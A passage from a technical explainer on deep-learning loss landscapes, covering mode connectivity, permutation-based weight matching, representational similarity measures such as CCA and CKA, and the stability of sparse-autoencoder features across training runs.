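In a few cases, widening the student raised the threshold slightly. The calculation assumes an extremely large number of inputs, and Annesi and colleagues expect this increase to disappear in problems of realistic size. They didn't train the networks, so a narrow student that starts without this information might still learn the task. Their result suggests why adding neurons could help a network that already has enough of them.

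### How to diagnose a small network

None of these tests settles the question alone, but in combination they narrow it down. All the comparisons below use training loss.

1. **Check that training has finished.** Train several times longer and try other learning rates. If the loss keeps falling, the run was slow, and it is too early to call it stuck.
2. **Train at least 20 networks from different random starts.** The gap between a run and the best run is the least that the run could have improved. A narrow spread doesn't show that the runs are good.
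3. **Change the optimiser and the batch size.** If one method reliably reaches a lower loss at the same width, the other was leaving some of the network's capacity unused.
4. **Look for a better network of the same width.** Train a much wider network, remove whole neurons until it has the width in question, and fine-tune it. A lower loss than any of the earlier runs proves that they ended above the approximation error.
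5. **Give the network a task that it can certainly do.** Use the outputs of one trained small network as the targets for new networks of the same width. The lowest possible loss is now zero, so failures are failures of training. This task may be easier than the real one, so success is weaker evidence than failure.
6. **Add one or two neurons, then many.** If a couple of extra neurons make most of the failed runs succeed, the network was probably stuck. If every run improves a little with each added neuron, it was more likely too small.

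If the loss doesn't improve in any of the first four steps, the network is probably too small. Proving that requires a known lower limit on the loss, which is usually not available for real data.

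## Are the good solutions of different training runs the same solution?

In the 2015 study, the widest networks ended with almost the same loss wherever they started. The runs may still have found different solutions, because two networks with equal loss can have different weights and even compute different functions.

The sum of two ReLU neurons, max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x), fits the examples x = 1, y = 1 and x = 2, y = 2 exactly with the weights (0.3, 0.7). The weights (0.5, 0.5) give the same function. The weights (1, −5) also fit both examples but give a different function, which outputs 5 at x = −1, where the other two networks output 0. On real data, two classifiers that each get 5 percent of the test images wrong can disagree on up to 10 percent of the images.

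Most research on this question asks whether a path of low loss joins the weights of two trained networks.

### Counting the copies of a solution

Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer doesn't change the network's function, so a layer of n different neurons has n! equivalent orderings. Each solution of the 25-unit networks in the 2015 study has about 1.6 × 10²⁵ copies, and each solution of the 500-unit networks has about 10¹¹³⁴. With several hidden layers, the counts for the layers multiply. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) put the total at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for three layers of 512 neurons and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet-50, a common image network.

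Every hidden neuron's starting weights are drawn at random in the same way, so training is equally likely to produce any ordering of the neurons. Two runs that learned the same neurons would almost never have them in the same order. A landscape can have an enormous number of minima but only a few different solutions.

Because of these copies, comparing weights directly can be misleading. The two neurons that fit y = 1 at x = 1 and x = −1 in the first section compute |x| with the weights (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Halfway along the straight line between these settings, both weights are 0, so the output is 0 everywhere and the loss is 1. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along the line exceeds the linear interpolation between the losses at its two ends. Here it is 1, although the two networks are copies of each other.

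### Curved paths

A bent path does better if the network has a neuron to spare. With two neurons, every path between these copies reaches a loss of at least 0.5, because the first weight has to cross zero, and at that moment the second neuron can fit only one of the examples. Now add a third neuron with weight 0, so that the copies are (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The following path has zero loss throughout:

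1. Shift the first neuron's weight to the third, which gives (0, −1, 1).
2. Shift the second neuron's weight to the first, which gives (−1, 0, 1).
3. Shift the third neuron's weight to the second, which gives (−1, 1, 0).

The straight line between the copies still has a barrier of 1.

In 2018, Draxler and colleagues and, separately, Garipov and colleagues found paths of low, almost constant loss between image networks trained from different random starts. They adjusted each path to keep the loss along it low, and some of the resulting paths had only two straight segments. Garipov and colleagues called this mode connectivity. It was surprising because the loss on the straight line between two trained networks is usually high, which had suggested that the networks lay in separate valleys.

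Kuditipudi and colleagues attribute these paths to spare neurons. They call a solution dropout-stable if it is possible to remove at least half of the neurons in each hidden layer and rescale the rest without raising the loss by more than ε. They prove that any two dropout-stable solutions are connected by a path along which the loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses by more than ε.

With one hidden layer, the path from network A to network B uses the same two kinds of move as the paths described earlier for layers of N neurons. First, A's output weights move in a straight line until half of its neurons are silent. The silent neurons then take on the input weights of the half of B's neurons that matter. Next, the output weights move in a straight line from A's neurons to B's. This silences A's remaining neurons, which can then become the rest of B's neurons.

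This explanation suits wide networks better than narrow ones. Half of a 50-unit network is a 25-unit network, and in the 2015 runs even the best 25-unit network had a training loss about 0.015 higher than the worst 50-unit network. The allowance ε would be at least that large unless better 25-unit networks exist. The same comparison between 250 and 500 units gives a gap of about 0.0015. Narrow networks may still have low-loss paths between them, since dropout stability is sufficient for such paths but not necessary.

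Kuditipudi and colleagues also derived ten-segment paths from a second property, that a network's output barely changes when noise is added to its layers. Their upper bound on the loss along these paths falls as the square root of the narrowest layer's width grows, if everything else stays the same. Both results concern the kind of solution that training finds. Kuditipudi and colleagues also built an overparameterised two-layer network in which some of the best solutions have no low-loss path between them.

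*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) proves a theorem that makes no assumption about training. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, limited input weights and a penalty on the output weights. The smallest rise in loss needed to move between any two settings of the weights with near-optimal loss shrinks at least as fast as the width to the power −1/(n + 1), where n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, halving this bound requires about 2.5 × 10³⁰ times as many neurons. The bound is very pessimistic for trained networks: in Baturin's experiments, the loss rose by less than 0.00002 on the best path found for each of 720 pairs with at least 16 neurons.

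### Straight lines after reordering

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) went further in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. They conjectured that if networks are wide enough, the hidden units of most solutions found by stochastic gradient descent can be reordered so that no loss barrier remains on the straight line between any two of those solutions. The solutions would then lie in copies of a single basin, one for each ordering of the hidden units.

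They first measured barriers without reordering. The table shows how much the share of misclassified training images increases at the midpoint of the line.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 1,024 neurons | 0.017 | 0.317 | 0.486 | 0.797 |
| Two convolutional layers | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.310 | 0.486 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.885 | 0.844 | 0.897 | 0.990 |

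Averaging the weights of two ResNet-18 networks produces a network that does about as badly as random guessing, which gets 90 percent of images wrong with ten classes and 99 percent with a hundred. In the shallow networks, the barrier rises with width, peaks at about the width needed to fit the training data, and then falls. Very narrow networks probably have low barriers partly because the two trained networks already have high error, which leaves less room for error to rise between them.

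Testing the conjecture means searching through the orderings. Entezari and colleagues write that trying them all is feasible up to 24 neurons and give the number as 2 × 10¹³, but that is 16!, whereas 24! is about 6 × 10²³. For larger layers they used simulated annealing, which tries random swaps. These are the barriers between MNIST networks with one hidden layer:

| Hidden neurons | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps | After 50,000 steps |
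|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.470 | 0.190 | 0.055 |
| 32 | 0.430 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| 64 | 0.271 | 0.121 | 0.048 |

The barriers were still falling when the search ended, so part of the remaining barrier is due to the incomplete search. Even so, the 1,024-neuron networks had a lower barrier without reordering.

Entezari and colleagues also compared pairs of separately trained networks with pairs made by shuffling the neurons of a single trained network, which satisfy the conjecture by construction. Across more than 3,000 networks, the two kinds of pair had similar barriers as width, depth and data varied. This supports the conjecture less than it appears to, because averaging the weights of any two networks whose neurons aren't aligned can produce a network that performs at chance level, and the averaged deep networks were all close to that level.

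### Matching neurons between networks

Ainsworth and colleagues replaced the random search with three ways of pairing up neurons:

- **Matching activity.** They ran the same images through both networks and paired the neurons whose outputs were most alike. This is an assignment problem, like giving each worker one job, and fast exact methods exist.
- **Matching weights.** They looked for the ordering that makes the two sets of weights agree most, without using any data. With several hidden layers the exact problem is intractable, so they improved one layer at a time until nothing changed.
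- **Training the ordering.** They adjusted the ordering to lower the loss at the midpoint. This gave the lowest barriers and took by far the longest.

All three methods removed the barrier on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, standard-width versions of ResNet-20 and the image network VGG-16 kept a clear barrier after matching, but it fell to zero as the networks widened. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) reports that reaching zero took about 32 times the standard width for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports large barriers in ResNet-20 after matching at one and two times the standard width. On ImageNet, matching cut the barrier for a standard network by 67 percent.

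Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, also found that matching removed the barrier between fully connected networks when they were wide but not when they were narrow. In convolutional networks, a barrier usually remained even at large widths, and it grew with large learning rates. They suspect that training then finds really different solutions.

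Nobody knows why narrow networks keep a barrier. The matching methods may miss a suitable ordering, the networks may have learned different things, or some other symmetry may separate them. Because there are so many orderings, Ainsworth and colleagues consider the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove at realistic widths. They constructed a small example with good solutions that no reordering connects, but ordinary training doesn't seem to find them. In their experiments, straight-line connections appeared only gradually during training, so they depend on the algorithm as well as the architecture.

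### Why width might lower the barrier

The theory in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) treats the neurons of a wide layer as a large random sample from a distribution that all runs share. Two large samples from the same distribution are easy to pair up, because each neuron in one has a close partner in the other. Two samples of only ten neurons from the same distribution may have no good pairing.

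Pairing neurons so that their weights are close is very hard when there are many inputs. Entezari and colleagues proved their conjecture for one hidden layer at random starting weights, with an error bound that shrinks as the width to the power −1/(2d + 4) for d inputs. For 100 inputs the power is −1/204, so the bound is useless in practice. Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, obtained a far better rate for student networks trained to copy a teacher network. Once the student is wide enough, the barrier after reordering shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves it. At smaller widths, the barrier goes up and comes down again as the width grows.

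Matching probably doesn't work mainly by bringing two networks closer together. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) reports that the orderings weight matching finds barely reduce the distance between the networks and mainly line up the directions in which each layer's weights act most strongly.

### Repairs and failures

Some of the barrier comes from the averaging itself. In the first hidden layer of an averaged network, each neuron's weighted sum is the average of the two original sums. If these have equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, their average has 70 percent of that variance. The next layer then receives a weaker signal than either network learned to use, and this weakening accumulates with depth.

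*REPAIR* (2022) describes this variance collapse and remedies it by rescaling each neuron in the averaged network so that its activity varies as much as in the originals. For a ResNet-18 of standard width on CIFAR-10, this cut the barrier after matching from 16 percent to 1.5 percent. The rescaled network no longer lies on the straight line between the two originals, so the result supports a looser version of the conjecture.

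Reordering also leaves out the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons, in which the input weights grow by a factor c and the output weight shrinks by the same factor. For example, the single neuron a·max(0, wx) computes the same function with a = w = 1 as with a = 0.1 and w = 10. At the midpoint, a = 0.55 and w = 5.5, so the output is about three times too large. The barrier grows without limit as c increases, and reordering can't remove it because there is only one neuron. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a similar result for networks with several layers. It suggests that barriers are low in practice because gradient descent reaches only a small part of the set of minima. Entezari and colleagues had left rescaling out for a related reason, that training tends to balance the sizes of the weights.

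Matching networks two at a time doesn't show that they all share one basin, because network B may need one ordering of its hidden units to match A and another to match C. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes this weak, pairwise form of connectivity from a strong form, in which one ordering of each network matches all the others. For three networks, the loss barriers under the strong form fell as the networks widened. This is the first evidence for the strong form, but it does not yet establish it.

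### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, have more symmetries than the networks above. Each layer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream. In many transformers, rotating this list and undoing the rotation in the surrounding weights leaves the output unchanged. Reordering the attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between words, also leaves the output unchanged.

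To test how much these symmetries matter, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, 2025) trained six-layer image transformers and small GPT-2 language models from different random starts. The table shows the loss barrier after each kind of alignment.

| Alignment | Image model, CIFAR-10 | Image model, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
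| Matching activity | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained reordering | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained reordering and rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Only the last method removed the barrier for the image models. It tunes the rotation to lower the loss near the midpoint, and rotating a stream of 256 numbers involves 32,640 independent angles. The rotation doesn't change what either end network computes, so the line between them is a fair test. For GPT-2, the remaining barrier of 0.41 means that the averaged model typically gives the correct next word piece about a third less probability than the originals do.

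Theus and colleagues also aligned image models of different widths, one with a stream of 256 numbers and the other with 512. Between the two, the loss rose noticeably near the smaller model and stayed low only towards the larger one.

Mixture-of-experts models send each word piece to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) matches the experts of two models, then the neurons inside each matched pair, and reports low-loss straight paths between the models. The models were fine-tuned, so they may have had more in common than networks trained separately from scratch.

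### Wide networks that merge without matching

Ito and colleagues questioned whether matching is needed. They averaged separately trained networks without matching them first and found that accuracy at the midpoint rose steadily with width. The table shows the drop in test accuracy at the midpoint for their widest networks, in percentage points.

| Network | Width | Data | No matching | Weight matching |
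|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 16× | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected | 16× | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11 | 16× | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20 | 32× | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Matching made the result worse on average in three of the four cases, though each figure comes from only three merges and varies a lot. The 5.1 points for ResNet-20 differ from the loss barrier of zero that Ainsworth and colleagues found after matching, perhaps because the two groups trained their networks differently. Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging did little harm in sufficiently wide networks.

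A four-neuron network shows how this can happen. Suppose network A computes |x| with its first two neurons, and network B computes it with its last two. The other neurons in each network have zero weights. Each active neuron has an input weight of 1 or −1 and an output weight of 1. Averaging the two networks halves both weights of every active neuron, so each contributes a quarter of what it did before, and the merged network computes ½|x|. Doubling the output restores |x|, even though the active neurons of A and B are in different positions.

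If B had learned a different function, the merged network would act as an ensemble, averaging the outputs of the two networks up to a constant factor. Ito and colleagues found this in their wide networks, where the merged outputs were almost proportional to the sum of the two networks' outputs. The constant factor shrinks the outputs, which doesn't change which label scores highest but raises the loss. The loss barrier approached zero only after they rescaled the outputs. They attribute the ensemble behavior to weight matrices that use only a few directions, so that the two networks barely interfere. It disappeared when they weakened weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training.

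### What follows from a low barrier

Reordering neurons doesn't change what a network computes, so a zero barrier after reordering means that no ridge separates equivalent versions of the two networks on a straight line. This weakens the picture of many isolated valleys that happen to be equally deep. For wide networks, many of the good minima probably belong to one connected region and its reordered copies. But two networks can have a low barrier between them without having matching neurons, as the four-neuron example shows, and they can still compute different functions.

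Kiss and colleagues found evidence of this difference in ResNet-20 networks with 16 times the standard width. When they replaced one network's weights with a mixture of 90 percent its own and 10 percent a matched partner's, test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. The same step towards an unmatched network lowered it by 0.07 points, and a step in a random direction left it unchanged. The partner's weights therefore contained something useful that the first network lacked. At one and two times the standard width, the gain was negligible.

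In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) trained five networks on MNIST until the activity in their last hidden layers had settled into nearly the same simple geometry. They rotated these layers into each other's coordinates and attached the output weights of one network to the activity of another. From the average outputs for each digit, they identified which network the output weights came from in all 20 pairings. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120, the lowest the test can give with five networks. The rotation left an error of about 13 percent, so the test may partly detect how well each pair fits together.

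Barriers are also a poor test of whether a small network is stuck. The two copies of |x| are both global minima, yet the barrier between them is 1. The barrier between any two points on the first section's plateau of dead neurons is zero, but all of those points are bad minima.

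## Do wider networks learn more similar features?

Wide networks can merge well even when their neurons don't match, so a low barrier is weak evidence about what each network has learned. To compare features more directly, researchers run the same inputs through two networks and compare the activity of their hidden layers. A feature is a property of the input, such as a vertical edge in an image, that a neuron or a direction in a layer's activity responds to.

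According to the universality hypothesis, different networks learn much the same features when they train on similar data. Simon and colleagues count common representations across models among the universal phenomena that point toward a theory of deep learning. If the popular account of bad minima were right, we might expect universality to hold for wide networks but not for narrow ones, which would end up in different minima.

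### Four networks with the same accuracy

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks that reach similar performance from different random starts also learn similar features. They trained four versions of AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional layers, on ImageNet photographs. The four networks correctly labeled 58.65, 58.73, 58.79 and 58.84 percent of the validation images.

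For each neuron, they computed the correlation between its activity and that of every neuron in the same layer of another network. Among the 96 neurons in the first layer, each neuron's highest correlation ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1. The best-matched pairs responded to almost identical image patches, while the worst-matched neurons had no real counterpart. On average, neurons matched best in the first layer and worst in the fourth.

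Several neurons can share the same best partner. When Li and colleagues required every neuron to have its own partner, the well-matched pairs mostly stayed the same, but many of the other matches became much worse. They suggest that one network may use six neurons for a group of related patterns, such as faces, where the other uses five. The sixth neuron then has to pair with an almost unrelated one.

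They also predicted each neuron's activity from a few neurons in the other network. Small groups of neurons often covered the same set of patterns in both networks, although the individual neurons differed. Whether the networks learned the same features therefore depends on whether we compare single neurons or groups.

All four networks had the same width, so the experiment didn't test whether width matters. It found that networks with nearly equal accuracy can have partly different neurons.

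### Three ways to compare two layers

Let X be a table of a layer's activity, with one row per example, one column per neuron, and each column's average subtracted. Let Y be the same kind of table for a layer in another network.

Neuron matching pairs each neuron i in the first layer with a different neuron π(i) in the second. For two layers of n neurons, the score is the best average correlation that any pairing achieves:

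matching = max over π of (1/n) · Σ corr(Xᵢ, Y_π(i)).

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares weighted sums of neurons instead. It first finds the two sums, one from each layer, that correlate most strongly:

ρ₁ = max over w and s of corr(Xw, Ys).

CCA then finds the pair of sums with the next highest correlation, ρ₂, among pairs uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The simplest CCA score is the average of the ρ's.

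Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is high when the two networks treat the same pairs of examples as similar, because the numerator also equals the sum of the products of matching entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Those two tables hold the similarity of every pair of examples in each network.

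The scores can disagree even in a small case. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and there are three possible patterns of activity across four examples, p = (1, 1, −1, −1), q = (1, −1, 1, −1) and r = (1, −1, −1, 1), all uncorrelated with each other.

| First layer | Second layer | Matching | CCA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q | q, p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p, q | p + q, p − q | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 10p, q | p, 10q | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
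| p, q | p, r | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10p, q | 10p, r | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9999 |

All three scores ignore the order of the neurons. Matching also ignores how strongly each neuron responds, but it falls when the same information is spread over the neurons differently. CCA ignores every reversible linear mixing of the neurons, including changes in strength. CKA ignores rotations and an overall change of scale, but the strongest patterns dominate it. It is almost 1 in the last row, even though half of the neurons differ, and almost 0 in the third row, where the neurons carry the same two patterns.

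CCA can also make wide layers look similar when they are not. With the averages removed, four examples leave room for only three independent patterns, so any two layers with three independent neurons each have a CCA score of 1, whatever they learned. Kornblith and colleagues proved that no score that ignores all reversible linear mixing can distinguish layers that have as many independent neurons as there are examples. Unrelated layers look partly alike even when they have fewer neurons than examples. For two unrelated layers of 500 neurons on 1,000 examples, the average squared correlation ρ² is about 0.5.

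To compare the scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten 10-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, each from different initial weights. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3 percent of the time, and average CCA did so 1.4 percent of the time. A version of CCA that gives more weight to patterns that account for more of a layer's activity was right 11.1 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. In transformers, all the scores did better than guessing.

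### Studies that vary the width

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) developed that weighted version of CCA in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* and used it to compare networks of different widths. They trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with a different number of filters per layer in each group. Wider networks were more similar to each other. The correlation between a group's CCA distance (one minus the weighted similarity) and its test accuracy was −0.96, so groups with more similar networks tended to be more accurate.

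They expected this from the lottery ticket hypothesis. If a wide network is more likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky starting weights, then several wide networks are more likely to contain the same one. The result fits this idea, but also simpler explanations. Two networks that are each right on 75 percent of images must agree on at least 50 percent, and two that are right on 90 percent must agree on at least 80 percent. Accuracy alone therefore makes the last layers of good networks more similar.

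Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with CKA. As width increased, the CKA between runs of the same width approached 1, and it did so at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. But two networks shared only a small part of each layer, mainly its strongest patterns. In the layer before the output, the shared part had about ten dimensions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Two layers can therefore have a CKA close to 1 without sharing most of their weaker patterns.

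*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) found an exception in ResNets up to ten times the standard width. Very wide or very deep networks contained a long run of consecutive layers with nearly identical representations, as measured by CKA, which the paper calls a block structure. Within a block, a single pattern accounted for most of the activity, and each layer passed it on to the next. The block appeared in every training run, but its content differed, so the CKA between the blocks of two networks was low. Layers outside the blocks were fairly similar across runs.

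The blocks appeared in networks that were large relative to their training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on a smaller part of the dataset, narrower networks developed them too. Adding width past a certain size, which depends on the task, can therefore make part of a network less similar across training runs.

It is less clear how different the blocks really are, because CKA depends heavily on the strongest pattern. Two layers can share all their patterns and still have a CKA near zero if a different pattern dominates each layer, as in the third row of the table above.

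Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, reported much lower similarity than the other studies. They looked for the largest groups of neurons in two networks whose activity can be reconstructed from each other. Their method starts with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly removes any neuron whose activity is not close to a weighted sum of the activity of the other network's remaining neurons. When no more neurons can be removed, the share left is the similarity.

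In most convolutional layers of VGG networks and ResNets, this share was very low, and in deep networks it was almost zero. It was higher near the input and often near the output. Wang and colleagues attribute the similarity near the output to the labels, which both networks have learned to predict. They did not determine whether the networks really learn different features or the measure is unsuitable.

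The measure is strict. If the other network's neurons explain 81 percent of a neuron's activity, the unexplained part is still 44 percent as long as the neuron's activity vector, so with a tolerance of 30 percent, the method would remove that neuron. The main experiments also didn't vary width, so they are evidence against strong universality but not against an effect of width.

### Looking alike without shared neurons

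Two wide layers can have a high CKA even if no neuron in one has a close counterpart in the other. Suppose the activity of every neuron is a random mixture of D independent, equally strong patterns, and that each neuron draws its mixture separately. Two layers of n such neurons have nothing in common except the pool of patterns. Their CKA is approximately

n / (n + D + 1).

The table gives this value for D = 20 and the typical correlation between a neuron and its best match in the other layer.

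| Width | CKA | Correlation with best partner |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.6 |

CKA between two wide layers approaches 1 because each layer averages over many random mixtures, and both averages settle on the same similarities between examples. Individual neurons become alike far more slowly. The layers would need tens of millions of neurons for a typical neuron's best match in the other layer to reach a correlation of 0.9.

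Morcos and colleagues also point out that if each neuron is a random draw from the same distribution, the CCA distance between two layers goes to zero as they widen. However, they compared a random sample of 128 filters whatever the width of the network, so averaging over more neurons can't explain their trend. Averaging could explain part of the trend that Kornblith and colleagues found.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested whether individual neurons become more alike in wider networks. They trained ResNet-20 networks up to 32 times the standard width and paired the neurons of separately trained networks so that their activations agreed as closely as possible. The matching score stayed almost constant as width grew, even though the loss barrier between the matched networks fell.

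They attribute the falling barrier largely to robustness to noise. Wide networks also tolerated averaging with a network of random weights, which has no learned features, better than narrow ones did. At every width except the narrowest, two untrained networks had a higher matching score than two trained ones, so training seems to make the neurons of separate networks less similar.

Many different sets of neurons work equally well, but individual neurons still matter, and a randomly rotated layer doesn't work as well as the original. Brown and colleagues tested this by rotating a trained layer at random, freezing it and retraining the layers after it. Accuracy fell about as much as if they had never trained the frozen layer.

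The early layers seem to influence which set of features a network learns. When two networks shared the same frozen first two blocks, the neurons in their later layers matched much better. This held for vision transformers and for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network.

### Do small networks differ because they are stuck?

The evidence doesn't establish that small networks learn different features because they get stuck in different bad minima, or that large networks learn the same features because they reach equally good minima, though the popular claim about bad minima suggests both.

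Networks can learn different features without being stuck in bad minima. In another experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels and five on randomly shuffled labels. All ten reached near-zero training loss, so none was in a bad minimum. Yet in the later layers, even the networks trained on correct labels were clearly different from each other. The networks trained on shuffled labels were as different from each other as from those trained on correct labels.

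A stuck network can also share most of its features with a successful one. In the stuck six-neuron student described earlier, five neurons each point about 18 degrees away from a teacher neuron. By the closed formula for ReLU neurons, the outputs of each such pair have a correlation of 0.93. The wrong-way neuron has a correlation of about −0.42 with the teacher neuron it should have copied. Every successful student copies all six teacher neurons exactly, so five of its six neurons have close counterparts in the stuck student.

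Getting stuck in a bad local minimum makes features less similar across runs in this setting, because separate runs can leave different teacher neurons unlearned. Among students with just enough neurons to match the teacher, the larger ones get stuck most often. If this were the main source of differences between runs, these students' features would become less similar as the networks grew.

A simpler reason for small networks to differ is that they have too few neurons to learn every feature. In Şimşek and colleagues' work, an 8-neuron student with a 20-neuron teacher copies seven of the teacher's neurons and averages the other 13. There are 77,520 ways to choose the seven, and all give the same loss because the teacher's neurons are interchangeable. If two runs copy independently chosen sets of seven, they share about 2.5 neurons on average, or 35 percent.

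With the same teacher, 16-neuron students learned a different kind of solution, in which each neuron roughly copies a different teacher neuron and none averages several. Two such students have an average of 12.8 of their 16 copied neurons in common, or 80 percent. No better solution is known for either size, so these students may not be stuck in bad local minima. The wider students are more alike because they have room for most of the teacher's features.

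Training settings also matter. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of identical shape with different initial weights and learning rates, and found that their solutions fell into five distinct groups.

None of these width studies measured how far the final loss of its narrow networks was above the lowest loss possible at that width. They therefore don't show that small networks learn different features because they get stuck in bad local minima. A direct test would compare the features of stuck and successful runs at the same width, on a task where the lowest possible loss is known.

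A theory of why large networks agree also does without bad minima. van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, assume that a network is flexible enough for its architecture not to constrain how two nearby examples move during training. If the starting weights are small, the distance between the two examples in the hidden layer ends at

distance² = c · (distance between the inputs) · (distance between the targets),

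where c depends on how fast the layers before and after the hidden layer learn. With c = 1, two inputs that are 1 apart and have targets 4 apart end up 2 apart in the hidden layer, whatever the random start. With large starting weights, the final distance depends mostly on the random start instead.

Van Rossem and Saxe's theory fitted the training of several kinds of deep network after they estimated the learning speeds for each. It predicts that large networks learn similar distances between examples, which is the kind of similarity CKA measures, but not that their neurons match. It also suggests that the scale of the starting weights can matter as much as width.

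### Features at bad minima

Stronger results exist for the simplest teachers and students. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that students learn which inputs matter to the teacher even at bad minima. Their Theorem 8 covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no biases and normally distributed inputs. If the student has no negative output weights, then at any local minimum of the population loss, every student neuron that contributes to the output points within the teacher's subspace, the set of all weighted sums of the teacher's directions.

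For a teacher with three neurons and 100 inputs, this subspace has at most three dimensions. Two students stuck at different bad minima therefore still ignore the same 97 or more directions, and their neurons can differ only within this subspace.

The proof splits each student neuron's weights into a part inside the teacher's subspace and a part perpendicular to it. At a local minimum, stretching the perpendicular parts doesn't change the loss to second order. But if any perpendicular part were nonzero, stretching it would increase the student's average squared output, which the proof shows is incompatible with a local minimum.

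When the orthogonal teachers of the earlier experiments have as many neurons as inputs, their subspace is the whole input space, so the theorem gives no information about them. It also doesn't cover students with negative output weights, which ordinary networks usually have.

By Theorem 12, student neurons at a critical point have at most two distinct directions per teacher neuron when there are two inputs and the output weights are positive. With a three-neuron teacher, a student with 1,000 neurons has at most six distinct directions at such a point, so nearly all its neurons are duplicates. The limit can't be lower in general, because for every odd number of teacher neurons from three upward, some critical point reaches it.

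The two theorems limit the directions and number of features, but they don't guarantee that two students learn the same ones. Duplicates also explain why neuron matching can give a low score to two wide networks with the same features. If one student has 400 copies of a feature and the other has 600, a one-to-one pairing matches 200 of those copies with neurons for other features.

### Neurons and features in language models

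Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neuron activity over 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in language models trained from five different random starts. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs in different models. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 neurons per layer, six times as many as the widest layer in the 2015 MNIST study, so width alone doesn't produce matching neurons here either.

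Single neurons may be the wrong thing to compare. Language models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, so a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few for each input. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature.

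In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained sparse autoencoders on two large models that turn text into lists of numbers. They usually count two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between their directions is at least 0.7. The table shows how many features matched between autoencoders trained from different random starts. The last column multiplies the share that matched by the dictionary size.

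| Dictionary size | Features matched | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 470 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 3,560 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 17,900 |

Dictionary size is a setting of the autoencoders, not the width of the layers under study. The autoencoders had different random starts, but the language model and its layer widths stayed the same. The table therefore shows how reproducible the autoencoders' results are, not whether two language models learn the same features.

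As dictionaries get larger, a smaller share of their features match, but many more match in total. Peng and colleagues' theory fits this pattern. They assume that a model has a fixed set of basic features and prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common ones first. A larger dictionary also has to include rare features, which may be harder to learn reliably. In support of the theory, about 70 percent of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary reappeared in every larger one.

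The match also depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in autoencoders trained on a billion tokens, about 64 percent of features were stable across random starts when the autoencoder used 64 features per input, about 56 percent with 128 and almost none with 256. With 64 or 128 features per input, stability generally rose with more training, so low agreement can mean that the autoencoder hasn't trained for long enough.

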